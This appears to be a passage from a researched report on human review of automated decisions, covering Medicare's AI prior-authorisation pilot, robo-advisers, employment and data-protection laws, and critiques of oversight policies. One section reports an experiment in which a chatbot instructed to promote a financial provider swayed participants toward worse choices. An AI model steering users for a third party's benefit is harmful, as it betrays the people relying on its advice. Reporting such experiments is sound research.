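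The first independent results appeared in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the use of these services in the six states with changes in the rest of the country. In the trial's first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the other states, and the other services fell by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that the use of services that didn't need approval did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the decline.

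The study doesn't show whether patients went without wasteful care or care they needed. It also doesn't separate refusals, the only cases in which a clinician made the final decision, from the effect of the paperwork. If a clinic used to give 1,000 injections and now gives 850, reviewers may have refused some of the missing 150, doctors may have stopped requesting others, and some may still be awaiting approval.

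Delay was a problem for some patients. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours each quarter for an injection in his spine. In February 2026 he arrived to learn that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The two trips took ten hours of driving for one injection, though nobody appears to have disputed that he needed it.

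CMS has acted on complaints about speed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that the agency ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting its slow reviews. TechTarget describes government records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation. They show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or correction plans concerning delays, technical faults and poor communication.

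There is little evidence about the decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports an estimate from federal and company officials that 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved on the first try. Cohere Health, the company there, says its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care. Both statements can be true, because clinicians may have refused the other requests or sent them back for more documents. A high refusal rate could mean that the trial is catching wasteful care, that doctors are still learning the forms, or that clinicians are too ready to refuse whatever the software doesn't approve.

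Critics of WISeR expect automation bias, since busy clinicians may defer to the software. CMS could test this by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals and approvals without seeing the software's recommendations. The sample would include patients who never appealed. If the independent doctors often disagreed with the companies' clinicians, and mostly in cases where those clinicians had followed the software, that would be good evidence that the final human decision added little.

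## Robo-advisers and what a human adviser adds

A *robo-adviser* is an online service that uses an algorithm to recommend or manage investments with little or no human contact. An investor can entrust her life savings to one without speaking to anyone, whereas American health insurers generally need a clinician's signature before they can refuse care as medically unnecessary. *Hybrid advice* combines this automated management with access to a human adviser, who often explains the portfolio but doesn't choose it.

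There is good evidence that some human advisers keep clients in a hybrid service longer than others do, and some evidence that people follow advice more readily if a human has worked on it. There is much less evidence on whether human advisers notice important facts that software misses.

### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Klass and Perelman (2018), in *The Transformation of Investment Advice*, describe what most of these services have in common. A typical one works like this:

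1. The client answers an online questionnaire about her age, income, goals and attitude to losses.
2. The software turns her answers into a risk score.
3. It matches the score with a model portfolio, usually a mix of cheap funds that each track a whole market.
4. It buys the funds and regularly checks whether the mix has drifted.
5. If it has, the software *rebalances*, which means trading until the mix is back on target.

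Suppose a client has $10,000 and a target of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds. If shares rise by 20 per cent and bonds don't move, she has $7,200 in shares and $4,000 in bonds. Her target for shares is now 60 per cent of $11,200, or $6,720, so the software sells $480 of shares and buys bonds.

In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied a hybrid service run by the fund company Vanguard. The service was the world's largest robo-adviser in 2019. Its algorithm assigned clients to one of five investment plans based on their risk tolerance and when they would need the money. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) found that most clients ended up on just two of the five. Two people with very different lives can therefore easily get the same portfolio, which is a problem only if those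 differences should affect how they invest.

### What the form leaves out

Laura Bennett, an invented client, is 41 and has saved $60,000. She tells a robo-adviser that the money is for her retirement in 24 years and that she would keep her investments if they fell by a fifth. The software gives her a high risk score and puts 80 per cent of her money in shares and 20 per cent in bonds, which is a sensible portfolio for someone who gave those answers.

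But Laura is about to get divorced, and next spring she will need $30,000 for a lawyer and the deposit on a flat. If shares fall by 30 per cent before then and bonds hold their value, her $60,000 will shrink to $45,600. After she takes out the $30,000, she will have $15,600 left for retirement instead of $30,000. She also owes $8,000 on a credit card at 22 per cent interest. If her portfolio earns 6 per cent, investing $8,000 instead of paying off the card earns her $480 a year and costs her $1,760 in interest.

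Klass and Perelman note that questionnaires vary by firm, and a firm could easily add a question about debts. The divorce is harder to catch, because Laura may not have told her husband yet or may not see what her marriage has to do with an investment account.

People who prefer human advisers might say that somebody who knew Laura would have found out. But a relationship with an adviser can help in several ways, and each needs its own evidence:

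| What an adviser might do | In Laura's case | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Find facts the client didn't volunteer | Learn about the divorce | How many hidden facts advisers and software discover |
| Notice contradictory answers | Ask why someone saving for 24 years wants to know how fast she can withdraw | How many planted contradictions each catches |
| Calm the client in a falling market | Persuade her not to sell everything | How many clients sell or leave after a fall |
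| Adapt to life events | Move $30,000 into cash | How soon the plan changes after the event |
| Earn her trust | Get her to pay off the card | Whether clients follow advice, and whether the advice is good |
| Answer for the advice | Explain a bad recommendation and put it right | Whether wronged clients get compensation |

### Missing facts and contradictory answers

Even a client who wants to be open may be unable to say what she needs. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) argues that, besides asking clients for their preferences, a financial adviser has to fill gaps in their knowledge and work out what they want from several uncertain answers. The study examined whether language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this.

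Language models may not do it reliably. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) summarises the study as showing that they may give unsuitable recommendations when a client's preferences are ambiguous or conflict with each other. It also cites Ross and Lo (2026), who found that the models may rely too much on a client's risk tolerance and respond little to her other circumstances. If Laura told a chatbot with that weakness about her divorce, it could still give her the same portfolio as the form did.

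But this doesn't show that human advisers would do better. To find out, researchers could send actors to human advisers and chatbots, instructed to mention a divorce only if asked a suitable question.

Human advisers also have biases that could stop them from listening. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) gave professional advisers and language models descriptions of clients and asked them to recommend portfolios. The human advisers tended to recommend portfolios like their own, though older and more experienced ones did so less. An adviser who keeps most of her money in shares might recommend too many shares to Laura, even if the adviser knew about the divorce.

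Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran an experiment at a large German savings bank to test whether bankers could improve on software's advice. They trained a model on more than a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default, then asked 27 bankers to advise whether a customer should invest in such loans. Each banker assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the model's estimate of the risk, and had the final say. The bankers earned €10 for a correct recommendation on loans that the researchers picked at random.

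The bankers' final recommendations matched the software's 70 per cent of the time. On average they were 3 percentage points less accurate, but with only 27 bankers, that difference could easily be chance. The result is roughly compatible with anything from 8 points less accurate to 2 points more accurate. So the overrides probably didn't help much, and they may have done some harm.

However, the bankers saw only the seven facts about each loan that the software had used, such as the borrower's income and occupation. They couldn't phone a borrower to ask whether he was about to lose his job, so the experiment tested their judgement but not their ability to find new facts. Allegheny County's hotline workers, who caught many of their own software's errors, could look up information it had missed.

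### Keeping clients calm

Some of the best evidence about human advisers comes from Greig and colleagues' study of a robo-advice service's clients between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm chose the portfolio, and a human adviser explained it and stayed in touch. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the study, identifies the service as Vanguard's. New clients got whichever adviser was free for a first call, so whether a client got a good one was largely chance.

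The researchers divided the advisers into two groups by how many of their other clients had stayed with the service. After three years, 90.6 per cent of clients with a high-retention adviser were still enrolled, compared with 86.8 per cent of clients with a low-retention adviser. The advisers had no significant effect on clients' portfolios or returns, so the difference must have come from something else they did.

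The gap between the groups widened when clients were losing money. Among clients of high-retention advisers, 0.33 per cent left each month when their average return since joining was positive and 0.43 per cent when it was negative. For the other clients, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.62 per cent.

Differences in meetings may explain this. High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client and the others spent 115, and nearly all of the difference came from meetings that the adviser had arranged. In bad markets, however, low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients than high-retention advisers did. Greig and colleagues conclude that reassurance works best before markets fall. This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned the number of meetings, and advisers who arrange more of them may also be better at explaining things.

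Because every client had a human adviser, the study compares advisers with each other and can't show how many clients would have left a service with no humans. It also measures whether clients left the service rather than whether they sold in a panic. The most common reason clients gave for leaving was wanting to manage their own money, and someone who does that can keep the same funds and stop paying the advisory fee.

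Vanguard benefits when clients stay, whether or not staying is good for them. Greig and colleagues estimate that the lower departure rate is worth about 0.26 per cent of a client's assets to the firm, and that having a high-retention adviser is worth as much to the client as a single payment of 9.6 per cent of her initial wealth, or $48,000 for someone with $500,000. But the estimate of the client's benefit comes from a model that infers how much clients value the service from their decisions to stay. The data would look much the same whether a client stayed because her adviser had helped her or because he was a good salesman.

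The authors have ties to Vanguard. Greig works there, and Stephen Utkus was a researcher there until 2020. Alberto Rossi was an unpaid consultant to the company so that he could use its data for his 2024 paper with Utkus. These ties are a reason to want similar research at a company with no role in the study, though they don't make the results wrong, and outsiders could hardly have got the data otherwise.

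### Divorce, debts and other changes

Laura also needs somebody to change her plan when her life changes. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi's slides on *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* list tax, mortgages, card debt and insurance, as well as investments, among the problems a household has to plan for. A service that handles only investments can invest her money well and still leave her worse off than if she had paid off her card.

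Greig and colleagues mention that advisers in the Vanguard service help with some of this, including tax, debt and estate planning. But they did not measure whether advisers changed plans after a divorce or an illness, or whether clients were better off as a result. Rossi and Utkus say such planning could be worth a great deal to clients, but they did not measure its value either.

A client is also more likely to mention a divorce to an adviser she already knows. During the study, only clients who had invested more with Vanguard had their own adviser, while the others spoke to whoever was available from a pool. With $60,000, Laura might well have been in the second group, so a hybrid service would not necessarily have given her an adviser she knew.

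Software could help here by asking clients each year whether anything has changed. If a client suddenly asked how to withdraw half her money, it could also pass her case to a human adviser. This would be cheaper than regular meetings with every client, though it would miss those who gave no sign of a problem.

### Trust, and whether the advice deserves it

In a survey published in 2019, Rossi and Utkus found that investors hire financial advisers largely to meet needs other than higher returns. A client who worries less because an adviser has explained her pension benefits from the advice, even if she could have bought the same funds herself.

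Investors also say they prefer human advisers. In July 2021, Vanguard surveyed 1,518 Americans who had at least $100,000 to invest and were already receiving advice. Vanguard's *The value of human and robo advice* reports that 93 per cent of those with a human adviser would want one again if they had to leave that adviser, including 17 per cent who would choose a hybrid service. Of those with a robo-adviser, 88 per cent said they would be willing to switch to a human.

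However, investors could say they were willing to switch without having to do it, and most of the robo-advised investors had presumably had the chance to hire a human adviser and hadn't. The survey also left out people with less than $100,000, for whom the price of advice probably matters most. Vanguard sells both automated and human advice, so it could benefit from either result.

The German experiment provides better evidence because customers made real investments. Yang and colleagues asked them to decide about ten loans, randomly assigned them one of three kinds of advice, and let them decide again. Some customers received the software's advice. Others received advice that bankers had produced with the software, and were told either that it was joint work or that it was a banker's alone.

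Customers followed the joint advice more than the software's, especially for riskier loans. They followed advice that they thought came only from a banker about as much as the joint advice, which suggests that they weren't responding to the combination of human and machine skills. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable with human advice but didn't believe it was more accurate.

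They were right not to believe it, because the software's advice and the joint advice were each correct for seven of the ten loans. Because the joint advice was mostly good, customers gained by following it more closely. But if a bank put a banker's name on bad advice, the same trust could cost its customers money.

People don't always trust humans more, either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which participants were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment recommendations than a financial professional's. The German project began in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since. Greubel and colleagues also cite a recent survey of 836 British investors, in which 54 per cent said they had used AI to get information about investments.

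### Cost, access and conflicts of interest

The best argument for robo-advisers is that most of their clients would otherwise have no adviser. Ji (2017) reports in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* that traditional advisers often require savings of at least $250,000. She cites a study in which fewer than 2 per cent of American middle-class households used a financial planner, compared with 60 per cent of affluent ones. Without the form, Laura might get no advice at all.

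Automated advice seems to improve many people's portfolios. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a tool that recommended which shares to buy and left the client to place the orders. Clients who had held shares in too few companies before using it (fewer than five, in D'Acunto and colleagues' 2018 working paper) ended up with less volatile portfolios and better returns. But the people who adopted the tool had already been getting better returns for the risk they took than those who didn't, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate its benefits.

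Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 people who managed their own investments before joining Vanguard's service. The share of their money in index funds rose from 46 to 81 per cent, and the share in international funds from 11 to 31 per cent. Their expected returns fell slightly, but the volatility of their portfolios fell by 15.8 per cent, so their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, rose by 16.1 per cent. They also spent about six hours less on their investments. Rossi and Utkus call these results descriptive, because people chose to join and may have been ready to change their portfolios anyway.

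The service was more expensive than managing without an adviser. The average annual charge on clients' funds fell from 0.23 to 0.10 per cent, but Vanguard added an advisory fee of up to 0.30 per cent. On $400,000, fund charges would fall from $920 to $400 a year, but the maximum advisory fee would add $1,200, bringing the total to $1,600. Robo-advisers are still cheap compared with traditional advisers. Half of the clients in this study had more than about $408,000 in their portfolios, so many could probably have hired a traditional adviser. We can't learn much from the results about people whom no adviser would take.

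Software can also avoid some human failings. It has no investments of its own to sway its recommendations, and it gives the same recommendation to any two clients who give the same answers. But a company can build its own interests into the software. Greig and colleagues found that clients had 97.4 per cent of their money in products from the company that ran the service. Those funds charged very low fees, so this probably did clients little harm, but a company with expensive funds could do the same.

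Greubel and colleagues tested how much harm a conflict of interest could do. Participants in an online experiment decided how much to invest regularly in an index fund, then chose between two providers. Both tracked the same imaginary index, but one charged less for each purchase and took a larger share of the money at the end. For a saver who invests x each time, where b is the charge on each purchase and a is the share taken at the end, the final amount is proportional to

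(x − b)(1 − a)

Suppose the first provider charges €1 per purchase and 10 per cent at the end, and the second charges €5 and 2 per cent. For someone who invests €100 a month, the result is 99 × 0.90 = 89.1 with the first provider and 95 × 0.98 = 93.1 with the second, so the second is better whatever the market does. For someone who invests €20 a month, the first is better, at 17.1 compared with 14.7. For every monthly amount except the one where the two are equal, one provider is better, but it is hard to see which without doing the sums.

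Some participants could ask a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the providers. The share of people who chose correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

Other participants got advice from a person who earned a commission for steering them to a particular provider. These advisers also swayed participants' choices, but less than a chatbot presented as the bank's. The chatbot raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than the human advisers did when promoting the better provider, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Most of the human advisers were ordinary participants. Professional advisers came closer to the chatbot's results but didn't match them. All the human advisers had to use text chat, so the experiment doesn't show how clients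 would respond to an adviser they had known for years.

### Who answers for the advice

If Laura loses money, she will want somebody to explain the advice and perhaps compensate her. Yang and colleagues suggest that customers may feel more comfortable if a human shares responsibility for a decision. But an adviser who sympathises with Laura doesn't necessarily owe her anything, and a company can be legally responsible for advice that no human gave.

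In the United States, investment advisers are *fiduciaries*, which means they must act in the client's interest. The Supreme Court interpreted the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as imposing this duty in a case about an adviser who bought shares, recommended them to clients, and sold his own when the price rose. The duty's two main parts are loyalty, which means putting the client's interests first, and care, which means giving competent advice that has a reasonable basis. In February 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, confirmed that these duties apply to robo-advisers registered with the SEC.

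People disagree about whether a robo-adviser can fulfil an adviser's legal duties. Ji describes critics in the investment industry, the press and regulatory agencies who doubted that an automated service could ever exercise enough care. Some were advisers who stood to lose clients to robo-advisers. Ji, who was a law student at the time, replies that the critics misunderstand what the law requires of human advisers.

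Klass and Perelman develop this reply, arguing that the duty of care depends on the service the client has agreed to. Human advisers often limit their services too, for example by managing one part of a client's money and disclaiming responsibility for the rest. In 1994 the SEC proposed a rule on what advisers must ask, and said that a comprehensive financial plan might require details of the client's debts and marital status. It never adopted the rule, but Klass and Perelman take the proposal to imply that a narrower service would require less information. Both worked at the law firm Morgan Lewis, which had published a report with the same conclusion in 2016.

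On this view, the robo-adviser may have done nothing wrong by not asking Laura about her marriage. Its contract was to invest $60,000 for 24 years, and it did so competently. A human adviser with the same limited contract might not have asked either.

In *You Say Fiduciary, I Say Binary*, Duffy and Parrish (2021) accept part of this argument. They find that robo-advisers can meet the fiduciary standard when they give limited investment advice, but may not when they offer broader services, such as a retirement or estate plan. They propose that regulators should specify which services robo-advisers are suited to and prohibit them from providing the others.

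The two sides therefore agree about a narrow service that is described accurately. But Laura may not understand how narrow the service is. If the website offers to "plan your retirement", she could reasonably assume that the company has asked about everything that matters. A contract clause limiting the service may protect the company from a lawsuit, but it won't lead her to pay off her card. The company would help her more by telling her on the form, before she signs up, that the service ignores debts and that people with card debts should usually pay them first.

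Ji thinks regulators should worry less about care and more about loyalty, because a company can program its conflicts of interest into an algorithm. She proposes requiring companies to disclose these conflicts more clearly. But disclosure may not be enough. In the later chatbot experiment, participants followed the chatbot just as much when they knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. A chatbot that argues with people is different from an ordinary robo-adviser, and a better warning might work. Still, a rule against recommending a worse fund would protect clients who don't read warnings or don't know how to act on them.

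### Who can override the algorithm

In the services described here, the client has the most important power, which is to refuse the plan at the start or leave later. Companies differ in how much control they give her in between. The tool that D'Acunto and colleagues studied left every trade to the client, while Vanguard's service traded automatically once she had accepted the plan.

*Do robots make us better investors?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, explains that people are more willing to rely on automated advice if they keep some control, but that their interference may make it less effective. Rossi and Utkus cite an experiment in which researchers offered German households unbiased and beneficial advice, and very few followed it. They conclude that advice works much better if it is carried out automatically. Requiring Laura to approve each trade might therefore give her more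 control but make her portfolio worse.

Human advisers in a hybrid service may have less power than clients expect. Vanguard's clients could in principle ask an adviser to change their investments, but Rossi and Utkus heard that this rarely happened. If Laura told her adviser about the divorce, an adviser who could move $30,000 into cash would help her much more than one who could only explain why the algorithm had put it in shares.

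The company's staff can override the software for every client at once, for example by halting trading when markets fall fast. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and shares fall by 20 per cent. To get back to 60 per cent shares, the software would sell $4,800 of bonds and buy shares. If the company stops that trade, the client misses a $480 gain if shares then rise by 10 per cent, or avoids a $480 loss if they fall by another 10 per cent. Unless the staff can predict the market, the halt is a gamble with her money. It also abandons the rule she signed up for at a time when many people find it hardest to follow.

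A halt makes more sense when something has gone wrong with the market or the software. If a faulty data feed showed a fund at half its real price, the software would calculate that clients held too few shares and start selling their bonds. Somebody should be able to stop that immediately. Even when the software is working properly, waiting a day might save clients money if trading costs are unusually high.

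An investment company can check afterwards whether such an override helped, by using market prices to estimate what each client would have had if the software had kept trading. It could publish this comparison after every halt. A court can't check a decision to detain a defendant in this way, because it never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

Clients should also know before they join that the adviser can stop managing their money in a crisis. American advisers must disclose all material facts, and this one seems clearly material. Laura, who has a deposit to pay in the spring, would especially need to know whether she could still withdraw her money during a halt.

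## How laws in different sectors require human review

The law requires a human check for many automated decisions, though robo-advisers can work without one. The rules differ on when the reviewer acts, what the reviewer must do and who can enforce the requirement.

| Sector and place | When the human acts | What the human must do | Who can enforce it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sector, EU (GDPR, Article 22) | Before the decision or, where an exception allows automation, on request | Consider all relevant data, with power to change the result | Data protection authorities and courts | 2018 |
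| Any sector, UK | Usually on request, after the decision | Know the system's limits and consider new evidence, with power to change the result | ICO and courts | 2026 |
| Work through apps, EU (Platform Work Directive) | Before the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, and again on request | Decide, with power to override the software | National authorities and courts | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
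| Discipline and dismissal, California (SB 947) | Before the decision, if the employer relies mainly on software | Corroborate the software's output or reject it | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | 1 July 2027 |
| Private Medicare plans, US | Before a refusal on medical grounds | Consider the patient's own history, with suitable expertise | CMS | 2024 |

Only the British rule generally waits for the affected person to object.

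### Governments and high-risk AI

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is "high" or "very high". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, quotes the directive's 2021 text, which also requires specific points in the process where a human can intervene.

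Concentrating human review on high-impact decisions makes sense when there are too few staff to read everything, but who gets that protection depends on how the government rates each system. If software that could stop somebody's benefits received a moderate impact rating, no human would have to make the final decision.

Washington State law allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions get "meaningful human review".

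The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These duties apply from December 2027. Under Article 14, the overseer's aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". This aim applies to the system as a whole and doesn't by itself entitle a loan applicant to have someone reread their application.

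### When software recommends a dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, he had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, partly over its requirements for notifying workers. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

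Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies "primarily" on it must have a human corroborate the result. An employer who relies on it less than that doesn't have to arrange a review.

In an invented case, Rosa Delgado packs orders in a warehouse in Fresno. Software ranks the packers by how many items they scan per hour and recommends dismissing her. For three weeks, her scanner had a failing battery and missed a fifth of what she packed.

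If her manager relies mainly on the ranking, a person must check it against the data behind it or other information, such as her supervisor's evaluations, her work or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the ranking, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it to dismiss her.

This could save Rosa's job if the reviewer talks to her supervisor, who knows about the battery. But the law also lets the reviewer rely solely on the data that went into the ranking, and the scan log would confirm that Rosa scanned very little. A reviewer who relied on that log would have no independent record to check it against, unlike Allegheny County's hotline workers.

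"Corroborate" is also an awkward instruction because it means looking for evidence that supports the dismissal. Most people's personnel files contain something unflattering, so a reviewer who wants to confirm a dismissal can probably find it. A better rule would also require the reviewer to look for evidence against the dismissal and to ask Rosa.

When the employer dismisses Rosa, it must give her a separate notice in plain language stating that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The notice must also name somebody she can contact and tell her that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can ask for a description of her data. But the law gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the dismissal, so the only review it guarantees takes place before she learns of the decision. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, gives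 drivers a right to a review.

The law doesn't define "primarily", but it partly addresses this problem by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once somebody shows that software was used to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put a similar burden on Uber. However, an employer who privately concludes that the ranking was just one factor won't send the notice, so Rosa may never learn that there was a ranking to ask about.

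Enforcement is weak. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, a right the legislature later removed. According to the National Law Review, employees can still sue to collect civil penalties on the state's behalf, but they can't recover lost wages or compensation for distress.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review costs the employer $60 in staff time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 12 per cent. A proper review with interviews might cost $300, which raises that threshold to 60 per cent. Punitive damages and legal fees could make skipping the review much more expensive, but only if someone brings a case. The National Law Review describes a federal bill that would let workers claim up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 for deliberate or repeated ones, but doesn't expect it to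 advance.

The National Law Review also reports a "specific carveout" for gig workers, such as Uber drivers, but no clause in the final text names them. The report probably reflects a change made during drafting. Earlier versions covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts, while the final one covers "employees" and their dismissal, although "deactivation" still appears once, in the clause on the burden of proof. A California driver would therefore first have to establish that she is an employee, which a driver in the EU doesn't need to do.

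A union can agree to waive the law if its contract protects members from algorithmic management in another way. Businesses covered by California's privacy law must also follow the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions.

### Forty-one policies and two flaws

Most of these laws assume that a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Green examined that assumption in 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores in criminal justice and the Allegheny tool. He chose those tools because they were controversial, so the documents don't represent all policies on human review.

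Green found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that under all three, people can't do the job the policies give them, and the policies then make bad software look safe.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to criticise. They don't cover most of the government software that people protest about, because judges and social workers already make the final decisions when it is used. An agency that automates a decision can avoid the restriction by adding an employee who approves everything. A right to request review afterwards relies on people the decision has already harmed to challenge it.

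Discretion gives officials real power, but Green cites many studies in which people used it badly. They rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. London police thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained people whose risk scores supported release.

Policies that ask for "meaningful" review don't define it, but Green finds three common elements:

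- the reviewer can disagree with the software,
- the reviewer understands how it works,
- the reviewer weighs all the relevant information and doesn't lean on the software too much.

He doubts that any of them helps much. Judges can already disagree with a risk score. Explanations have led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in one study, seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors. Automation bias has persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. Even people who don't simply follow a risk score start to give risk more weight than other considerations, apparently without noticing.

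This is strong evidence against assuming that review works. But many of the studies, like those Huq cites, concern predictions, so we can't learn much from them about simpler checks, such as finding that a scanner was broken. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also thinks better design could help, such as asking officials to form a preliminary view before they see the software's.

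His other objection, which would apply even if reviewers were excellent, is that a promise of human review reassures the public about software that an agency perhaps shouldn't use, and shifts the blame down to whoever signed the decision. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when people criticised it, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would check.

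Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use a score that may never change one. The court might answer that the score is one factor among several and changes the outcome only in close cases, but in those cases it would still determine how long somebody spends in prison.

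His example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the detective and commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, and he would ban police facial recognition. One can agree with him about the chief and still think ordinary police work would have prevented this arrest. A detective who knows that 96 in 100 matches are false has good reason to check where the man was that day.

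### Testing people and software together

Green doesn't want agencies to respond by removing the human. He proposes that an agency have to justify a system in writing before using it, and that the public or an elected body then approve or reject it.

The agency would first have to show that software belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was, and Green's candidates include predictive policing. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the software:

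| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Software has not proved reliable | Humans decide; software helps only if research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| Software has proved reliable | Software mostly or entirely decides | Humans decide; software helps only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that plans for people and software to work together must also test them together. Developers would first run cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public to find where the combination fails. They would then test the staff who will do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring them once the system was in use. None of the policies in Green's survey required such a test before deployment.

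Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of an approval process. City departments there need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology, and they must publish a report on how they will use it and discuss it at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them, as they already do for new regulations.

Green's rule would be demanding in bail cases. Bail decisions need discretion, so judges would decide alone unless research showed that a score helped. In Dane County's randomised trial, giving the commissioner the score had no clear effect on new offences or missed court dates, so under the rule the county would have had little basis for adopting it.

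Supporters of automation could fairly object that the rule is lopsided, because agencies must show that software works before using it but have never had to test the officials it would help. If those officials decide badly, keeping them in charge until the research is finished also does harm. Green would reply that agencies can improve their decisions in many ways without buying an algorithm.

Tests also have practical problems. Participants in an experiment may be more careful than a tired official with a queue of cases. A test also needs cases with known answers, which are scarce when nobody can observe how the people an agency refused would have fared if accepted.

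A written justification is reliable only if the agency is honest. The proposal for Robodebt misled Australia's Cabinet, which is a good reason to include Green's public review stage. If the government had published its plan to average people's income, a lawyer like Terry Carney could have objected before it sent the first letter.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

European regulators now share much of this scepticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out twelve assumptions that it considers wrong or too optimistic:

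- About the software: it will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people working with software: it doesn't influence their judgement, a decision with a human supervisor isn't automated, the supervisor has authority to decide, humans and machines do better together, the supervisor has the tools to override, explanations improve oversight, and oversight makes up for the system's faults.
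- About people: they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they intend to protect those affected.

The last of these gets little attention in most laws. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer could have every power the law requires and still refuse Helen because the officer thinks the bank wants her refused.

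From 2014 to 2019, a Polish scheme used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but this was difficult in practice because they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them.

These advisers rarely changed anything. According to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), they were told in their handbook that the system recorded every change, and warned by a trainer that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves.

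The EDPS is less convincing on Robodebt. Staff either had no meaningful part in the calculation or had to use averaging, whereas the EDPS says they could have overridden false debts but had targets to meet.

The EDPS also warns that explanations can create false confidence. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS still wants decisions to be explainable, preferably through models simple enough for a person to follow. This is defensible, because a reviewer can't check reasons she isn't given. But she has to compare the explanation with the evidence, since a neat explanation of a wrong result may be worse than none if it is all she sees.

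The Dutch guidance is more practical. The draft consists mostly of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns them not to treat it as a checklist. The authority published the draft for consultation in March 2025 and, according to its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), released a final version in July. Both versions are organised around people, technology, process and governance.

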